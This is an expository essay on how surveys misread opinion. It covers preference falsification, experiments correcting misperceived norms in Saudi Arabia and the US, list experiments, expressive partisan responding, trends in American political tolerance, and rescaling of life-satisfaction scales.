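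Kuran's example of fuller internalisation is the Indian doctrine of karma, which presents a person's caste as the result of their conduct in earlier lives. Nobody can check this claim against experience. Ethnographers have found low-ranked Indians who admit their doubts to close friends, but many others believe the doctrine, including people it places at the bottom. Kuran infers that earlier generations helped produce this belief by keeping quiet about their doubts. But the doctrine is so old that no record shows how many of the people who first professed it were pretending.

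## Hidden and exaggerated opinions in Saudi Arabia and the United States

Kuran's threshold model implies that people will act differently once they learn how many others share their opinion, even if their own opinion stays the same. Researchers can't rerun the revolutions of 1989 to test this, but they can correct one group's beliefs about what other people think, leave another group's alone, and compare what the two groups do. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues have done this in Saudi Arabia and the United States.

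### Saudi husbands and women's work

For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott recruited 500 young married men in Riyadh and surveyed them in groups of about 30. Each man said anonymously whether he agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others in the room agreed. Although 87% agreed, the average guess was 63%.

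The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man could choose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men told the true figure, 32% signed their wives up, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, husbands reported by telephone that 16% of wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group, and that 6% had been to an interview, compared with 1%. They also reported that 9% of wives in the informed group had a job outside the home, compared with 7% in the other group, but this difference could easily be chance.

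The men gave their own opinions before the correction, which was randomly assigned, so the two groups started with much the same private views. The correction might have persuaded some of them, because people can infer that a practice is acceptable when others approve of it. But only 13% were opposed to begin with, and the effect came mainly from men who had underestimated the others' support. The simplest explanation is that many husbands already approved but had worried about what other men would think.

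### Donations to an anti-immigrant group

*From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020), by Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, applies the same idea to an opinion that many people find offensive. Two weeks before the 2016 presidential election, the researchers surveyed 458 people online in states that Donald Trump was almost certain to win. They asked each person to authorise a small donation to an organisation that campaigns against immigration. They told some participants that their decision would be anonymous and others that a researcher might contact them about it. A random half also read that Trump was certain to win their state.

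Among people who had not read the forecast, 54% agreed to donate when the decision was anonymous and 34% when it was not. Among those who had read it, the figures were 47% and 46%. When the researchers went back to participants after the election, Trump's victory had given everyone the same information, and the gap had also closed among people who had never seen the forecast.

If news of Trump's popularity had made people more hostile to immigrants, anonymous donations should have risen. They were 7 points lower, which is within sampling error, while donations that others might learn about rose by 12 points. The gap between the two closed, but with only about 115 people in each of the four groups, the change is about twice its standard error, so its exact size is uncertain. Still, the experiment shows how an election could make a country look more xenophobic without changing anyone's private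 view. Part of the Republican decline in support for same-sex marriage could have the same cause.

### How misperception can arise from delay

In both experiments, people seem to have misjudged others' opinions because those opinions went unspoken. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) shows that widespread misjudgement can arise even if everyone is honest. Earlier mathematical models, including Kuran's, mostly held private attitudes fixed and let only public behaviour change. In the new model, private attitudes, public behaviour and people's beliefs about one another can all change.

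Each person in the model has an attitude *y*, from −1 for full support of an old norm to +1 for full support of a new one. Each also has a belief *ỹ* about the average attitude of everyone else. At every step a person supports the new norm in public (*x* = 1), supports the old one (*x* = −1) or stays silent (*x* = 0), whichever gives the highest value of

u = bx − c|x| + k₁yx + k₂ỹx

Here *b* is the practical benefit of the new norm and *c* is the cost of taking any public position. The third term rewards people for acting on their own attitude, and the fourth rewards them for doing what they think others approve of. Afterwards, attitudes and beliefs adjust, with *x̄* as the average public position of those who took one:

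new y = y + α₁(x − y) + β₁|x̄|(x̄ − y) + γ₁b

new ỹ = ỹ + α₂(y − ỹ) + β₂(x̄ − ỹ) + γ₂b

A person's attitude moves towards their own behaviour and what others visibly do, and the benefit of the new norm pushes it up. Their belief about what others think moves towards visible behaviour, and also towards their own attitude because people assume that others think as they do.

The delay arises because attitudes can change gradually, while public behaviour only switches from one side to the other. Someone whose attitude goes from −0.8 to −0.1 may still sincerely support the old norm in public, so nobody can see that they have nearly changed sides. Early on, few people have switched, so others see little behaviour that would lead them to revise their beliefs. Even people who have switched are slow to assume that others have done the same.

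A simpler invented example shows how large an error such a delay can produce. Suppose support for a reform rises steadily from 30% to 70% over 20 years, and everyone reports their view honestly. If people's estimate of that support moves a fifth of the way toward the true figure each year, they will estimate support at about 62% when it reaches 70%. If support then stays level, the error shrinks from about 8 points to under 3 within five years.

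Simulations of the full model produce the same rise and fall. Misperception peaks while attitudes are changing and disappears once they settle, but the share of people who publicly contradict their own attitude falls steadily. So a single survey that finds people underestimating support for a norm cannot show that anyone is hiding that support. In Saudi Arabia, the 24-point gap between the men's views and their guesses might have come from fear, recent change in attitudes, or both.

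The model is easier to illustrate than to test. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that 500 steps could represent 50 to 100 days for a habit like recycling, or 10 to 40 years for opinions on abortion. Because the length of a step can vary this much, the model could fit a gap of almost any duration. They also cite surveys in which people underestimate support for affirmative action where a majority favours it and overestimate support where only a minority does. This pattern is consistent with a delay in countries where opinion is crossing the halfway mark, but it would also appear if people had no idea and guessed near 50%.

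### Claims of mass falsification

The think tank Populace makes a stronger claim, that Americans misrepresent their opinions on a large scale. In 2022 it ran list experiments on 25 statements with 3,334 adults from the polling company YouGov's online panel, and compared the results with answers to direct questions. Populace's *Private Opinion in America* calls the direct answers "public" opinion and the list estimates "private" opinion. The 2024 survey covered 64 statements, with a main sample of 7,144 and extra samples of Asian, Black and Hispanic Americans. According to Populace's *Social Pressure Index*, when asked directly, 36% of Democrats said they trusted the government to tell the truth, but the private estimate was 5%.

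| Statement | Year | Asked directly | By list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racism is built into the economy, government and education | 2022 | 53% | 44% |
| Public schools focus too much on racism | 2022 | 43% | 33% |
| I had a mental health issue in the past five years | 2022 | 46% | 36% |
| Abortion should be legal in most cases | 2022 | 56% | 51% |
| Abortion should be legal in most cases | 2024 | 55% | 63% |
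| I trust the government to tell me the truth | 2024 | 22% | 4% |
| We live in a mostly fair society | 2024 | 37% | 7% |
| Americans may have to resort to violence to save the country | 2024 | 20% | 4% |
| The Holocaust is a myth | 2024 | 6% | 1% |
| Trump won in 2020 but fraud took the election from him | 2024 | 28% | 31% |

Many of the smaller gaps could be noise. Populace gives a margin of error of 1.2 points for the main sample in 2024, which is about right for a direct question. With the typical values from Blair and colleagues, the margin for the list estimates would be at least 4 points in 2024 and 6 in 2022, and larger if each person answered only some of the lists. In 2022, 16 of the 25 gaps were 6 points or less.

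Results for subgroups are noisier still, and some are hard to believe. In 2024, 40% of Generation Z and 37% of Millennials said directly that gun ownership should be illegal. The list estimates were 21% and 54%, which would mean the younger group exaggerated its opposition to guns while people slightly older hid theirs. Among the oldest Americans, 70% said they wanted to close the border with Mexico, but the list estimate was 26%. For Baby Boomers, the next generation down, the figures were 61% and 49%.

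The 31-point gap among Democrats is too large to be noise, though social pressure may not be the cause. If Democrats made up a third of the main sample and answered every list, the margin of error would be about 7 points. Even if they answered only a quarter of the lists, it would be about 14.

One reason for doubt is that the lists gave lower figures than the direct questions on 18 of the 25 statements in 2022, and higher figures on only six. The average difference was 3.6 points. The lists showed less agreement both that racism is built into American institutions and that schools focus too much on racism. Social pressure could produce both results if it pushed different people in different directions. But the share reporting a mental health issue was also 10 points lower on the lists, and one would expect people to hide such an issue when asked directly, not invent one. Artificial deflation,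 which also lowered the counts in the Russian list experiments, would explain all three results.

The 2024 survey has the same problem with opinions most people would be ashamed of. The share who called the Holocaust a myth was 6% when asked directly but 1% in the list estimate, and the share who thought violence might be necessary was 20% when asked directly but 4% in the list estimate. Populace suggests that younger Americans may feel pressure to question the Holocaust. More likely, some people on an online panel click "agree" without reading, which inflates the direct figure for any rare opinion. People who give the same count whatever is on the list would also pull the list estimate towards zero.

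Some list estimates were higher than the direct figures, including support for legal abortion in 2024, which was 8 points higher, so neither carelessness nor a uniform lowering of the estimates can explain the whole gap on trust. The wording of the statements may matter more. A lukewarm Democrat might agree, when asked directly, that they "in general" trust the government, but not count that statement among the items they agree with on a list. The same could happen with the statement that society is "mostly fair", which had the largest overall gap. Results for sharper statements were mixed. Asked directly, 53% called the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021 an attack on democracy, and the list estimate was 52%. But 52% said directly that the government should close the border with Mexico, compared with 33% by list. Both subjects divide the parties, so fear of other people's reactions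 does not obviously explain why people would misreport their views on one and not the other.

Respondents also gave their "public" answers online to a polling company, with no interviewer and no obvious audience, so a 31-point bias would be surprising. Blair and colleagues' analysis does not rule out a bias that large where researchers expect overreporting, but it would be near the top of the range. Many Democrats may well have less faith in the government than they admit, but the survey is poor evidence that only one in twenty has any.

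The two surveys are even less useful for measuring change. Between 2022 and 2024, support for legal abortion fell by a point when people were asked directly, while private support apparently rose by 12 points. The Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion between the surveys, so opinion may have shifted. But the control lists had four statements in 2022 and generally three in 2024, and a different list can change the estimate of private support without any change in opinion.

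### What students told interviewers

In August 2025, Forest Romm and Kevin Waldman reported in an essay for The Hill on their 1,452 confidential interviews with undergraduates at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan. Of these students, 88% said they had pretended to hold more progressive views than they did in order to succeed socially or academically. More than 80% said they had handed in coursework that misrepresented their views to suit a professor.

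Artificial deflation is not a concern here because the question was direct, and with so many interviews the sampling error is under 2 points. But the essay does not explain how the researchers chose the students, and two selective universities cannot represent American students in general. The question covers a student's whole life, so pretending once counts as much as pretending for four years. There was also no matching question about pretending to be more conservative. A student who sounds more progressive in a seminar may sound more conservative at home, so the survey cannot show whether the pressure comes mainly from one side.

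If nearly nine in ten students tell people in authority what they think those people want to hear, some may also have done so with the interviewers. A student who realized the study was about self-censorship could have guessed that the interviewers would be more interested in hearing students admit to it.

Students do hold back, as other Americans do. In the 2024 survey, 61% of adults and 72% of Generation Z said that in the past year they had avoided saying something they believed because others might find it offensive. When Populace put a similar statement on a list in 2022, the estimate was 50%, compared with 52% when people answered directly. But keeping quiet is different from claiming to hold a view one rejects. If opponents of a norm decline to answer a poll, it will have more missing answers and will overstate support for the norm among those who do answer, but by less than if the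 same people had claimed to support it.

### When partisans overstate their beliefs

People may also exaggerate their opinions even when they would lose nothing by giving a more moderate answer. Political scientists use the term *expressive responding* for giving an answer more partisan than one's actual belief to show support for one's side. After Trump claimed that his 2017 inauguration had drawn a record crowd, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of his crowd and of Barack Obama's much larger one in 2009, and asked which contained more people. About 15% of Trump's voters chose the photograph with the obviously smaller crowd, though they probably didn't believe it.

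Many observers suspected that Republicans were exaggerating when they told pollsters that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election through fraud. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, tested this in four online surveys between November 2020 and September 2021. They asked some respondents to set aside their feelings and answer honestly, and told others that people sometimes choose answers they do not believe in order to make a point. Neither message detectably reduced Republicans' stated belief in fraud. Letting respondents first say that electing Biden was the wrong decision also had no detectable effect, though it should have satisfied anyone who only wanted to complain about the result.

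In a list experiment, 52.7% of Republicans agreed that Biden won only because of fraud, compared with 55.0% when asked directly. The difference has a standard error of 5 points, so Republicans could have overstated their belief by as much as 12 points or understated it by as much as 7. In 2024, Populace also found almost no gap among Republicans, with 59% agreeing when asked directly and 61% in a list experiment.

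Graham and Yair also let people bet on predictions that could later be checked. Paying for correct answers about fraud would not have worked, because respondents who distrust researchers might name the answer they expect the researchers to reward. In November 2020, 26.6% of Republicans predicted that Trump would still be president on 21 January. When offered a choice of two tickets for a $100 draw, 20.9% picked the one that could win only if Trump was president that day. About a fifth of those who made the prediction therefore seem not to have meant it. In July 2021, 14.9% of Republicans predicted that Trump would return to office by the end of August, and 14.5% of a separate group bet on it for a $500 prize.

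With about a thousand people in the first draw and nearly five thousand in the second, a winning ticket was worth only around 10 cents on average, which some people might happily give up to back Trump. The bets also test predictions, and a person can believe that fraud decided the election without expecting a court to reverse it. Still, several methods gave similar results, and the journal version of the study, *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* (2024), reaches the same conclusion with an additional honesty prompt. However, only about half of those who endorsed the claim were confident it was true, and the rest thought it was probably true.

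*Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, from CCPP, a research centre at Northwestern University, describes another study, in which researchers interviewed the same people eight times during and after the 2020 campaign. They asked about false claims they had invented, some damaging to Democrats and some to Republicans. People who endorse anything that hurts the other side should endorse these too. Belief in the invented claims was similar whichever side they targeted, though the partisan difference grew modestly around the election. That growth matters more for trends than the average difference does, because a bias that comes and goes with elections can make opinions appear to swing.

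Answers about the economy swing in this way. Within a few months of Trump's 2024 win, Republicans became much more positive about the economy and Democrats much more negative. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports how Matthew Graham tested whether they meant what they said. In April and May 2025, he asked more than 2,800 adults to predict official figures for growth, unemployment and inflation that the government had not yet published. He offered a random group $2 for a correct answer.

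Republicans' predictions were 0.44 standard deviations more positive than Democrats' without the bonus and 0.38 with it, a reduction that is not statistically significant. The bonus made people try harder, as they took longer and looked up more information, but the thoughts they wrote down beforehand were much the same. Graham concludes that the partisan gap was mostly genuine. This evidence is limited, because a rough calculation from the sample size suggests the experiment could have missed a reduction of up to half the gap.

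A genuine gap could also arise even if people had seen the same things happen in the economy. Graham distinguishes lying from biased reasoning, in which people's feelings about the president influence the judgement they form when asked. Paying people would do little to remove a bias they do not notice. Their answers would be sincere but would still reverse at the next change of president.

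## American political tolerance from the 1950s to the 1970s

Sincere answers to an unchanged question can also produce a misleading trend over decades. The standard example is *political tolerance*, the willingness to let people express ideas one opposes. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, Americans became much more willing to let communists and atheists speak in public. Researchers who studied the change mostly took the answers as honest, but argued about whether Americans had come to care more about free speech or less about communism.

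### Stouffer's questions

The sociologist Samuel Stouffer surveyed Americans in 1954, at the height of Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against suspected communists. Stevens (2018) explains in *The Skeptics are Wrong Part 3* that Stouffer asked about communists, socialists and atheists because they were controversial at the time. The General Social Survey took up the questions in 1972. According to Kenworthy (2016) in *Tolerance*, it asked respondents whether such a person should be allowed to make a speech in their community, whether he should be allowed to teach in a college, and whether they would favour removing his book from the public library if some people wanted it taken out.

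In 1954, 27% of Americans would have let an admitted communist make a speech, and 37% would have let an atheist do so. By 1972 the figures were about 52% and 65%. The share who would let a communist teach in a college rose from 6% to about a third. Stouffer had predicted that Americans would become more tolerant as they met more kinds of people, and the new figures seemed to confirm it.

*An Alternative Conceptualization of Political Tolerance* (Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus, 1979) argued that much of the rise in Americans' political tolerance since the 1950s was an illusion. People can tolerate only what they object to, so someone who doesn't mind communists shows no tolerance by being willing to let them speak. By the 1970s, fewer Americans minded communists.

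A simple formula shows how much difference this could make. Let *o* be the share of people who object to communists and *t* the share of those objectors who would let them speak anyway. If everyone who does not object gives the tolerant answer, the share of tolerant answers is

M = (1 − o) + o × t

Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of Americans objected to communists in 1954 and 20% of those objectors would have let them speak. M, the total share who would let communists speak, is then 10% + 18% = 28%. If only 60% objected in 1972, and 20% of them would still have let communists speak, M is 40% + 12% = 52%. The increase from 28% to 52% almost exactly matches the measured rise, even though people who objected to communists were no more tolerant than before. But if 90% still objected in 1972 and the tolerant share of objectors had risen from 20% to 47%, M would also be 52%, and the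 rise in tolerance would be real.

List experiments cannot distinguish these two histories, because respondents are not hiding their views in either. Behaviour cannot distinguish them either, because a town that had stopped worrying about communists would also let more of them speak. The words in the question had not changed their meaning, as "gayest" had. Respondents in both years understood what an admitted communist was, but felt differently about him.

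### The least-liked group

Sullivan and colleagues therefore let respondents choose the group, so that everyone, whatever their politics, answered about people they opposed. Each person picked the group they liked least from a list of unpopular groups on the left and the right, or named another. Interviewers then asked whether members of that group should be allowed to make a speech, hold a rally or teach in a public school, and whether the government should be allowed to tap their phones.

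In a national survey in 1978, about half of respondents would have let their least-liked group make a speech, and about a fifth would have let its members teach in public schools. Sullivan and colleagues' 1982 book, *Political Tolerance and American Democracy*, argues that Americans were probably as intolerant as they had been in the 1950s and had only changed their targets. People disagreed about whom to silence, which the researchers thought protected every group from a hostile majority.

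The new method also weakened, but did not overturn, some familiar findings about who is tolerant. Chong, Citrin and Levy report in *The Realignment of Political Tolerance in the United States* (2022) that, in the book's figures, liberals were about 10 points more likely than conservatives to count as "more tolerant", and people with some college education were about 20 points more likely than those who had only been to grade school. Bobo and Licari (1989) also found that education increased tolerance of groups the respondent disliked, so greater sympathy for the groups on Stouffer's list does not fully explain educated people's tolerance.

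### Whether tolerance had really stayed the same

Nobody in 1954 had asked people about the groups they liked least, so Sullivan and colleagues had no earlier figure to compare with their own. They could show that Stouffer's questions might exaggerate a rise in tolerance, but they couldn't show that tolerance had not risen.

The closest thing to a baseline is Stouffer's 1954 finding that 27% would let a communist make a speech. People dislike their least-liked group at least as much as they dislike communists, so probably no more than 27% would have let their least-liked group make a speech in 1954. If half would have done so in 1978, tolerance of disliked groups had risen by more than 20 points. The different wording of the 1978 questions makes the size of the rise uncertain, but the comparison does not support the claim of little change.

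Even this rise might not be a change in values, because the method does not hold the strength of people's dislike constant. Everyone has a least-liked group, but an American who thought in 1954 that communists were about to overthrow the government had more reason to silence them than someone in 1978 had to silence a group they merely found repellent. The choice of groups also matters. *Freedom of Speech in the Post-Floyd Era* (Mutz 2023) notes that one study's list included the Black Panthers and the Symbionese Liberation Army, both of which had recently been involved in violence. A respondent who refused them a platform might have been worried about violence rather than their opinions.

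James Davis compared Stouffer's survey with the General Social Surveys of 1972 and 1973. He found that cohort replacement and rising education explained part of the increase in tolerance, but that people born in the same years had also become more tolerant. A change that affects every generation at once is called a *period effect*, and either fading fear of communism or a growing commitment to free speech would produce one. Cohort replacement is just as ambiguous, because people too young to remember McCarthy might be less afraid of communists without caring more about civil liberties. Davis therefore could not determine from these comparisons what had caused the increase.

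James Gibson criticized both measures. His *Pluralistic Intolerance in America* (1986) found that people who would repress left-wing groups would also repress right-wing ones. This undermines the idea that intolerant people cancel each other out, and suggests that Stouffer's questions measure something more general than feelings about the left. According to Mutz, the two methods produced many of the same findings when Gibson compared them in 1992. But Stevens reports that Gibson still considered Stouffer's questions unsuitable for measuring trends in tolerance generally. They could show which groups of Americans were more tolerant at a given time, provided everyone was reacting to much the same threat.

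John Mueller's *Trends in political tolerance* (1988) describes large fluctuations in measured tolerance over half a century and suggests that the public may have no attitude to tolerance that surveys can meaningfully measure. People may just react to whichever group is in the news. This fits the idea that survey answers depend on threats, but it is hard to reconcile with Gibson's finding that the same people tend to be intolerant of both sides.

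Some of the best evidence that tolerance really grew comes from a question Stouffer did not ask. In 1976 the General Social Survey began asking about a speaker who believes that Black people are genetically inferior. Chong and colleagues report that tolerance of this speaker rose until about 1990, at a similar pace to tolerance of communists and atheists. Racial prejudice was declining, so more people should have objected to the speaker, which alone would have lowered the share of tolerant answers. Because the share rose instead, people who objected had probably become more willing to let him speak. This evidence covers a later period than Sullivan and colleagues studied, but it counts against their view that apparent gains in tolerance only reflect softer feelings about the groups in the questions.

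### Racist speech since 1990

After 1990, tolerance of the racist speaker stopped rising, and by the early 2000s it was falling, while tolerance of the others continued to grow. Chong and colleagues averaged the answers on speeches, teaching and library books into a scale from 0 (fully intolerant) to 1 (fully tolerant):

| Respondents | Racist, 1976 | Racist, 2018 | Communist or atheist, 1976 | Communist or atheist, 2018 |
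|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Liberals | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Conservatives | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| College graduates | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Non-graduates | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Under 40 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 40 and over | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Average tolerance of racist speech barely changed, but it fell sharply among the groups that had been most tolerant. Liberals lost their lead over conservatives, graduates lost most of theirs over non-graduates, and the young became less tolerant than the old. Most of the change came through cohort replacement, as each generation after the baby boomers has been less tolerant than the one before.

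Tolerance also fell for other speech that demeans people for their race, sex or religion. In the late 1970s, 56% of Americans said that a humour magazine ridiculing Black people, women or other minorities should have the same right to publish as any other. In 2021, 37% did. Over the same period, support for letting a group buy a newspaper advertisement advocating war rose from 26% to 39%. The older and newer surveys drew their samples differently, so the exact changes are uncertain, but sampling is unlikely to explain why the two answers moved in opposite directions.

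Chong and colleagues also asked Californian voters in 2016 and 2020 whether a university should cancel a talk by a controversial speaker. Only 33% of liberals would have allowed a talk by someone who had said that colleges admit too many unqualified minority students, compared with 75% of conservatives. For a speaker who had said that stay-at-home mothers contribute nothing to society, the figures were 49% and 80%. Many liberals seem to apply a rule against demeaning groups of people, though less strictly for some groups than others. If they only wanted to silence the right, they should have been more lenient than conservatives towards the second speaker.

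Mutz used the least-liked method in four surveys between 2020 and 2022. Racist groups were now the most common choice, and 65% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans chose them in October 2022. But Democrats were less tolerant than independents of the group they had chosen even when it was not racist, and college graduates were more tolerant than non-graduates of both racist and non-racist groups. Mutz suggests that making an exception for racist speech may have made people readier to silence others they dislike. That would be a broader loss of tolerance than the General Social Survey shows, but less than three years of surveys is too short to establish such a change, and no long-running survey has used the least-liked method.

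### Changed values or changed beliefs about speech

Chong and colleagues describe the decline as a new conflict between freedom and equality, but acknowledge that people may instead have come to see offensive speech as a threat to minorities' safety and well-being. The difference matters for deciding whether anyone's values have changed. Suppose a person would allow a speech if

L > E × h

where L is how much they value free expression, E is how much they value equality, and h is how much damage they think the speech does to equality. L and E are values, whereas h is a belief about the world. A liberal who would have let a racist speak in 1976 but not in 2018 may care less about free speech or more about equality, or may care about both as much as ever and have become convinced that racist speech does more harm.

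Among older generations, people who supported racial equality were more willing than others to let racists speak, but among the youngest they were less willing. General liberalism, measured by questions on matters such as religion, sexuality and government spending, went with greater tolerance of racist speech in every generation. So the change is specific to racial equality, not liberal attitudes in general. However, the formula multiplies concern for equality (E) by the perceived harm of racist speech (h). If people come to believe that racist speech is more harmful, those who care most about equality will change their answers most, even if nobody cares about equality more than before.

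Recent graduates and liberals changed most, and they were also the most likely to have heard arguments for restricting hate speech. Those arguments combine factual claims, such as that slurs damage people's health, with moral claims about what minorities are owed, so hearing them could have changed people's factual beliefs, their values, or both. Respondents to the 2021 survey rated how dangerous each kind of speech was, but Chong and colleagues used the ratings to check how they had classified the speech, and there are no comparable ratings from the 1970s.

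People may also dislike racists more than they used to. Mutz points out that some of the apparent tolerance of racists in earlier decades may have come from people who did not strongly object to them. This is plausible, given that more than half of white respondents in 1990 rated Black people as less intelligent than white people. It explains less of the tolerance among college graduates and liberals, who were the most tolerant of racist speech in 1976 and probably among the least likely to agree with it.

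Sullivan and colleagues' objection therefore applies to the recent decline as well as to the earlier rise. If Americans let communists speak in the 1970s because communists no longer frightened them, that was not a gain in tolerance. If they now refuse to let racists speak because they have come to see racist speech as more harmful, they may value free speech as much as before. Survey questions about a value often name a group or policy, and people's attitude to that group or policy can change while the value does not.

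Researchers could reduce the problem by asking in every survey how much respondents object to each group and how dangerous they think it is. They could then track *t*, the tolerance of people who object, separately from *o*, the number who do. But *t* would still not be a pure measure of tolerance, because when a group becomes more acceptable, its mildest opponents stop objecting first. The remaining objectors are the most hostile, so *t* could stay flat or fall even if every one of them had become more tolerant.

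## Reported life satisfaction and the changing meaning of a scale

Life satisfaction is not a value, but it is relevant here because economists have tried to estimate how much the meaning of a satisfaction scale has changed. Answers about free speech could mislead because people's feelings about communists had changed, whereas with life satisfaction the meaning of the scores may have changed, so that a 7 stands for a better life than it once did.

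Surveys usually ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. In one common version, the Cantril ladder, the top step is "the best possible life for you" and the bottom step is the worst. At any one time, richer people give higher ratings than poorer people, and richer countries have higher averages. Yet in many countries the average has barely moved through decades of economic growth. Economists call this pattern the Easterlin paradox, after Richard Easterlin, who described it in 1974. Some economists dispute it, and *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) lists China and the countries of Central and Eastern Europe as exceptions.

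### Two explanations for a flat average

Easterlin's explanation is the *hedonic treadmill*, in which people expect more as they grow richer and so feel no better. The alternative is *rescaling*, a change in how people translate the same inner state into a number. On this view, people do feel better, but they rate their lives more strictly because they can imagine a better life than they could before.

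Suppose a woman's income doubles between 1990 and 2020 and she rates her life 7 in both years. The table gives her feelings in units of the 1990 scale.

| | Treadmill | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| How satisfied she feels in 1990 | 7 | 7 |
| How satisfied she feels in 2020 | 7 | 10.5 |
| What the top step stands for in 2020 | 10 | 15 |
| Her rating in 2020 | 7 | 7 |

Asking someone in 2020 to rate her life in 1990 may not show whether she has rescaled or is on a treadmill, because either could produce a low rating. If she remembers feeling a 7 in 1990 but the top of her scale has since risen from 10 to 15, she will answer 4.7. Easterlin argued that people on a treadmill also rate the past too low, because they remember what they earned rather than how they felt, and judge the old income by their new expectations. Prati and Senik accept that no study has definitively separated the two explanations.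 Their calculation shows what the trend in satisfaction would look like if rescaling were the correct one.

### Correcting the American trend

Prati and Senik write a person's rating as

LS = (h − k) / d

where *h* is how satisfied the person really is, *k* is how far the bottom of the scale has moved up, and *d* is how far the scale has stretched. In the first year *k* is 0 and *d* is 1. Later, someone whose real satisfaction is 8 will report 6 if the whole scale has shifted up by 2, or 7.3 if it has stretched by a tenth.

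Estimates of how Americans' use of the scale changed come from 19 national surveys from 1959 to 2008, in which people rated both their present lives and their lives five years earlier. People presumably use the scale the same way for both ratings in one interview. If they remember their feelings correctly, any difference between how Americans rated their lives in 1959 and how they later rated their lives in 1959 comes from a change in how they use the scale.

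In 1959, Americans rated their lives 6.58 on average. In 1964, they rated their lives of five years earlier 5.92 on average. Prati and Senik attribute 0.12 points of this gap to faulty memory, which raises the 5.92 to 6.04. If the scale only shifted, it moved up by 0.54, and the 1964 average of 6.81 is equivalent to 7.35 on the 1959 scale. If it only stretched, it did so by a factor of 6.58/6.04, or 1.09, and the 1964 average is equivalent to 7.42. One extra question cannot determine both *k* and *d*, so they repeated each calculation separately up to 2008.

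The uncorrected average rose by 0.7 points over the half-century, mostly where the data switch from one survey series to another. If the scale shifted, the corrected average roughly doubled; if it stretched, the average rose to about 2.5 times its starting level, reaching 17.2 on the 1959 scale. Income per person almost tripled over the same period.

The size of these results is hard to believe. An American using the 2008 scale would have rated the average life of 1959 at 2.7 under the stretch version and at 1.0, just above the worst possible life, under the shift version. Few Americans who remembered the 1950s would have rated it so low, which suggests that something other than rescaling contributed to the gap between ratings and memories.

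### How much depends on memory

The obvious candidate is memory. Prati and Senik estimated its bias by interviewing 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart, assuming that people's scales don't change in that time. People rated their lives of two weeks earlier 0.12 points lower than they had at the time. The calculation applies this figure to memories of five years ago, which assumes the bias is the same over both intervals. As a check, they asked 557 people in Britain which income bracket they had been in one and two years earlier, and found no difference in average error between the two. But people have more reason to flatter themselves about how much their lives have improved than about their past income bracket.

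The result depends heavily on the size of the memory bias because the error enters at every step. Averaged over the whole series, Americans rated life five years earlier about 0.8 points lower than Americans had rated it at the time. If memory bias accounted for that whole gap, the correction would disappear. Prati and Senik still found a rise with bias values up to 0.6, but by a rough calculation from their averages, it is only about 30% in the shift version, rather than a doubling.

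The method can also push the trend downwards. In Ukraine, the average rating was the same in 2023 as in 2018, before the full-scale Russian invasion, but people surveyed in 2023 remembered 2018 as much better than people had rated it then, so the corrected average fell by about two points. In France and Germany, 2020, the first year of the pandemic, looks good in the raw ratings but bad after the correction. The corrected results are more plausible than the raw ratings, and they rule out a memory bias that always makes the past look worse. The treadmill remains possible, since Ukrainians judging their old circumstances by wartime expectations would also have rated 2018 highly.

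Prati and Senik also report that their index tracks life events better than ordinary ratings do. In a British panel, events such as losing a job or paying off a debt explained 2.8% of the variation in changes in ordinary ratings, and 10% to 11% of the variation in changes in the index. But in the shift version, a change in the index is just a person's present rating minus their rating of the past, plus or minus a constant. The British participants gave both ratings and listed the events in the same interview, so the agreement is not surprising. The index also reverses a familiar finding about parents. In German data from the 1980s, ratings fell by 0.15 points after the birth of a child, while the stretch version of the index rose by 0.20. New parents may have become happier and stricter in their grading, or they may prefer to remember life without the child as worse than it was.

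An earlier study by the same two economists suggests the opposite. They showed members of a German panel nine pictures of how satisfaction might change over time, such as staying flat, rising, or rising and then falling, and asked which looked most like their own lives. *Shifts in subjective well being scales* reports that the chosen patterns closely matched the satisfaction people had reported over the years. This would be expected if people remembered accurately and used the scale consistently. Errors in memory and scale use could also have cancelled out, but that would take a coincidence.

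### Life events on a stretched scale

A second method does not rely on memory. If the satisfaction scale has stretched, so that each point covers a larger change in satisfaction, then losing a job should lower reported satisfaction by fewer points than it once did, provided it hurts as much as ever. Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, looked for this pattern in about 650,000 observations from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviewed the same people every year from 1991 to 2022.

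Harrison compared each person's rating with the one they gave a year earlier to estimate how much five events changed it: unemployment, the death of a partner, separation, a new relationship and moving in with a partner. The estimates allow for a person's age and for how common the event was among people of that age in their region. The effect of unemployment fell from roughly 0.6 points to 0.3. The effect of moving in with a partner also shrank, and that of a new relationship may have. The effects of separation and bereavement did not shrink. The average of the five effects, weighted towards the more precise estimates, fell by about 35% between the early 1990s and the early 2020s.

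If the true effects stayed the same, the scale stretched by a factor of 1/0.65, or 1.54. A German average of 7.4 would then correspond to about 11 on the scale of the early 1990s. The stretch is about 1.5% a year, close to the 2% a year that Prati and Senik's stretch version implies. The agreement gives some support to these estimates because one method relies on memory and the other does not. But the German figure is uncertain. When Harrison left out people who had already experienced an event, the average effect fell by only about 20%.

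A general stretch of the scale should shrink every effect by the same proportion, including that of bereavement. The estimated effect of bereavement grew by 17%, though the margin of error runs from a 37% fall to a 72% rise. More than half the weight in the average comes from new relationships and moving in together. These events may themselves have changed, much as a communist meant something different to Americans in 1972 than in 1954. If couples now move in together sooner and with less commitment, the move could matter less to them even if they use the scale in the same way.

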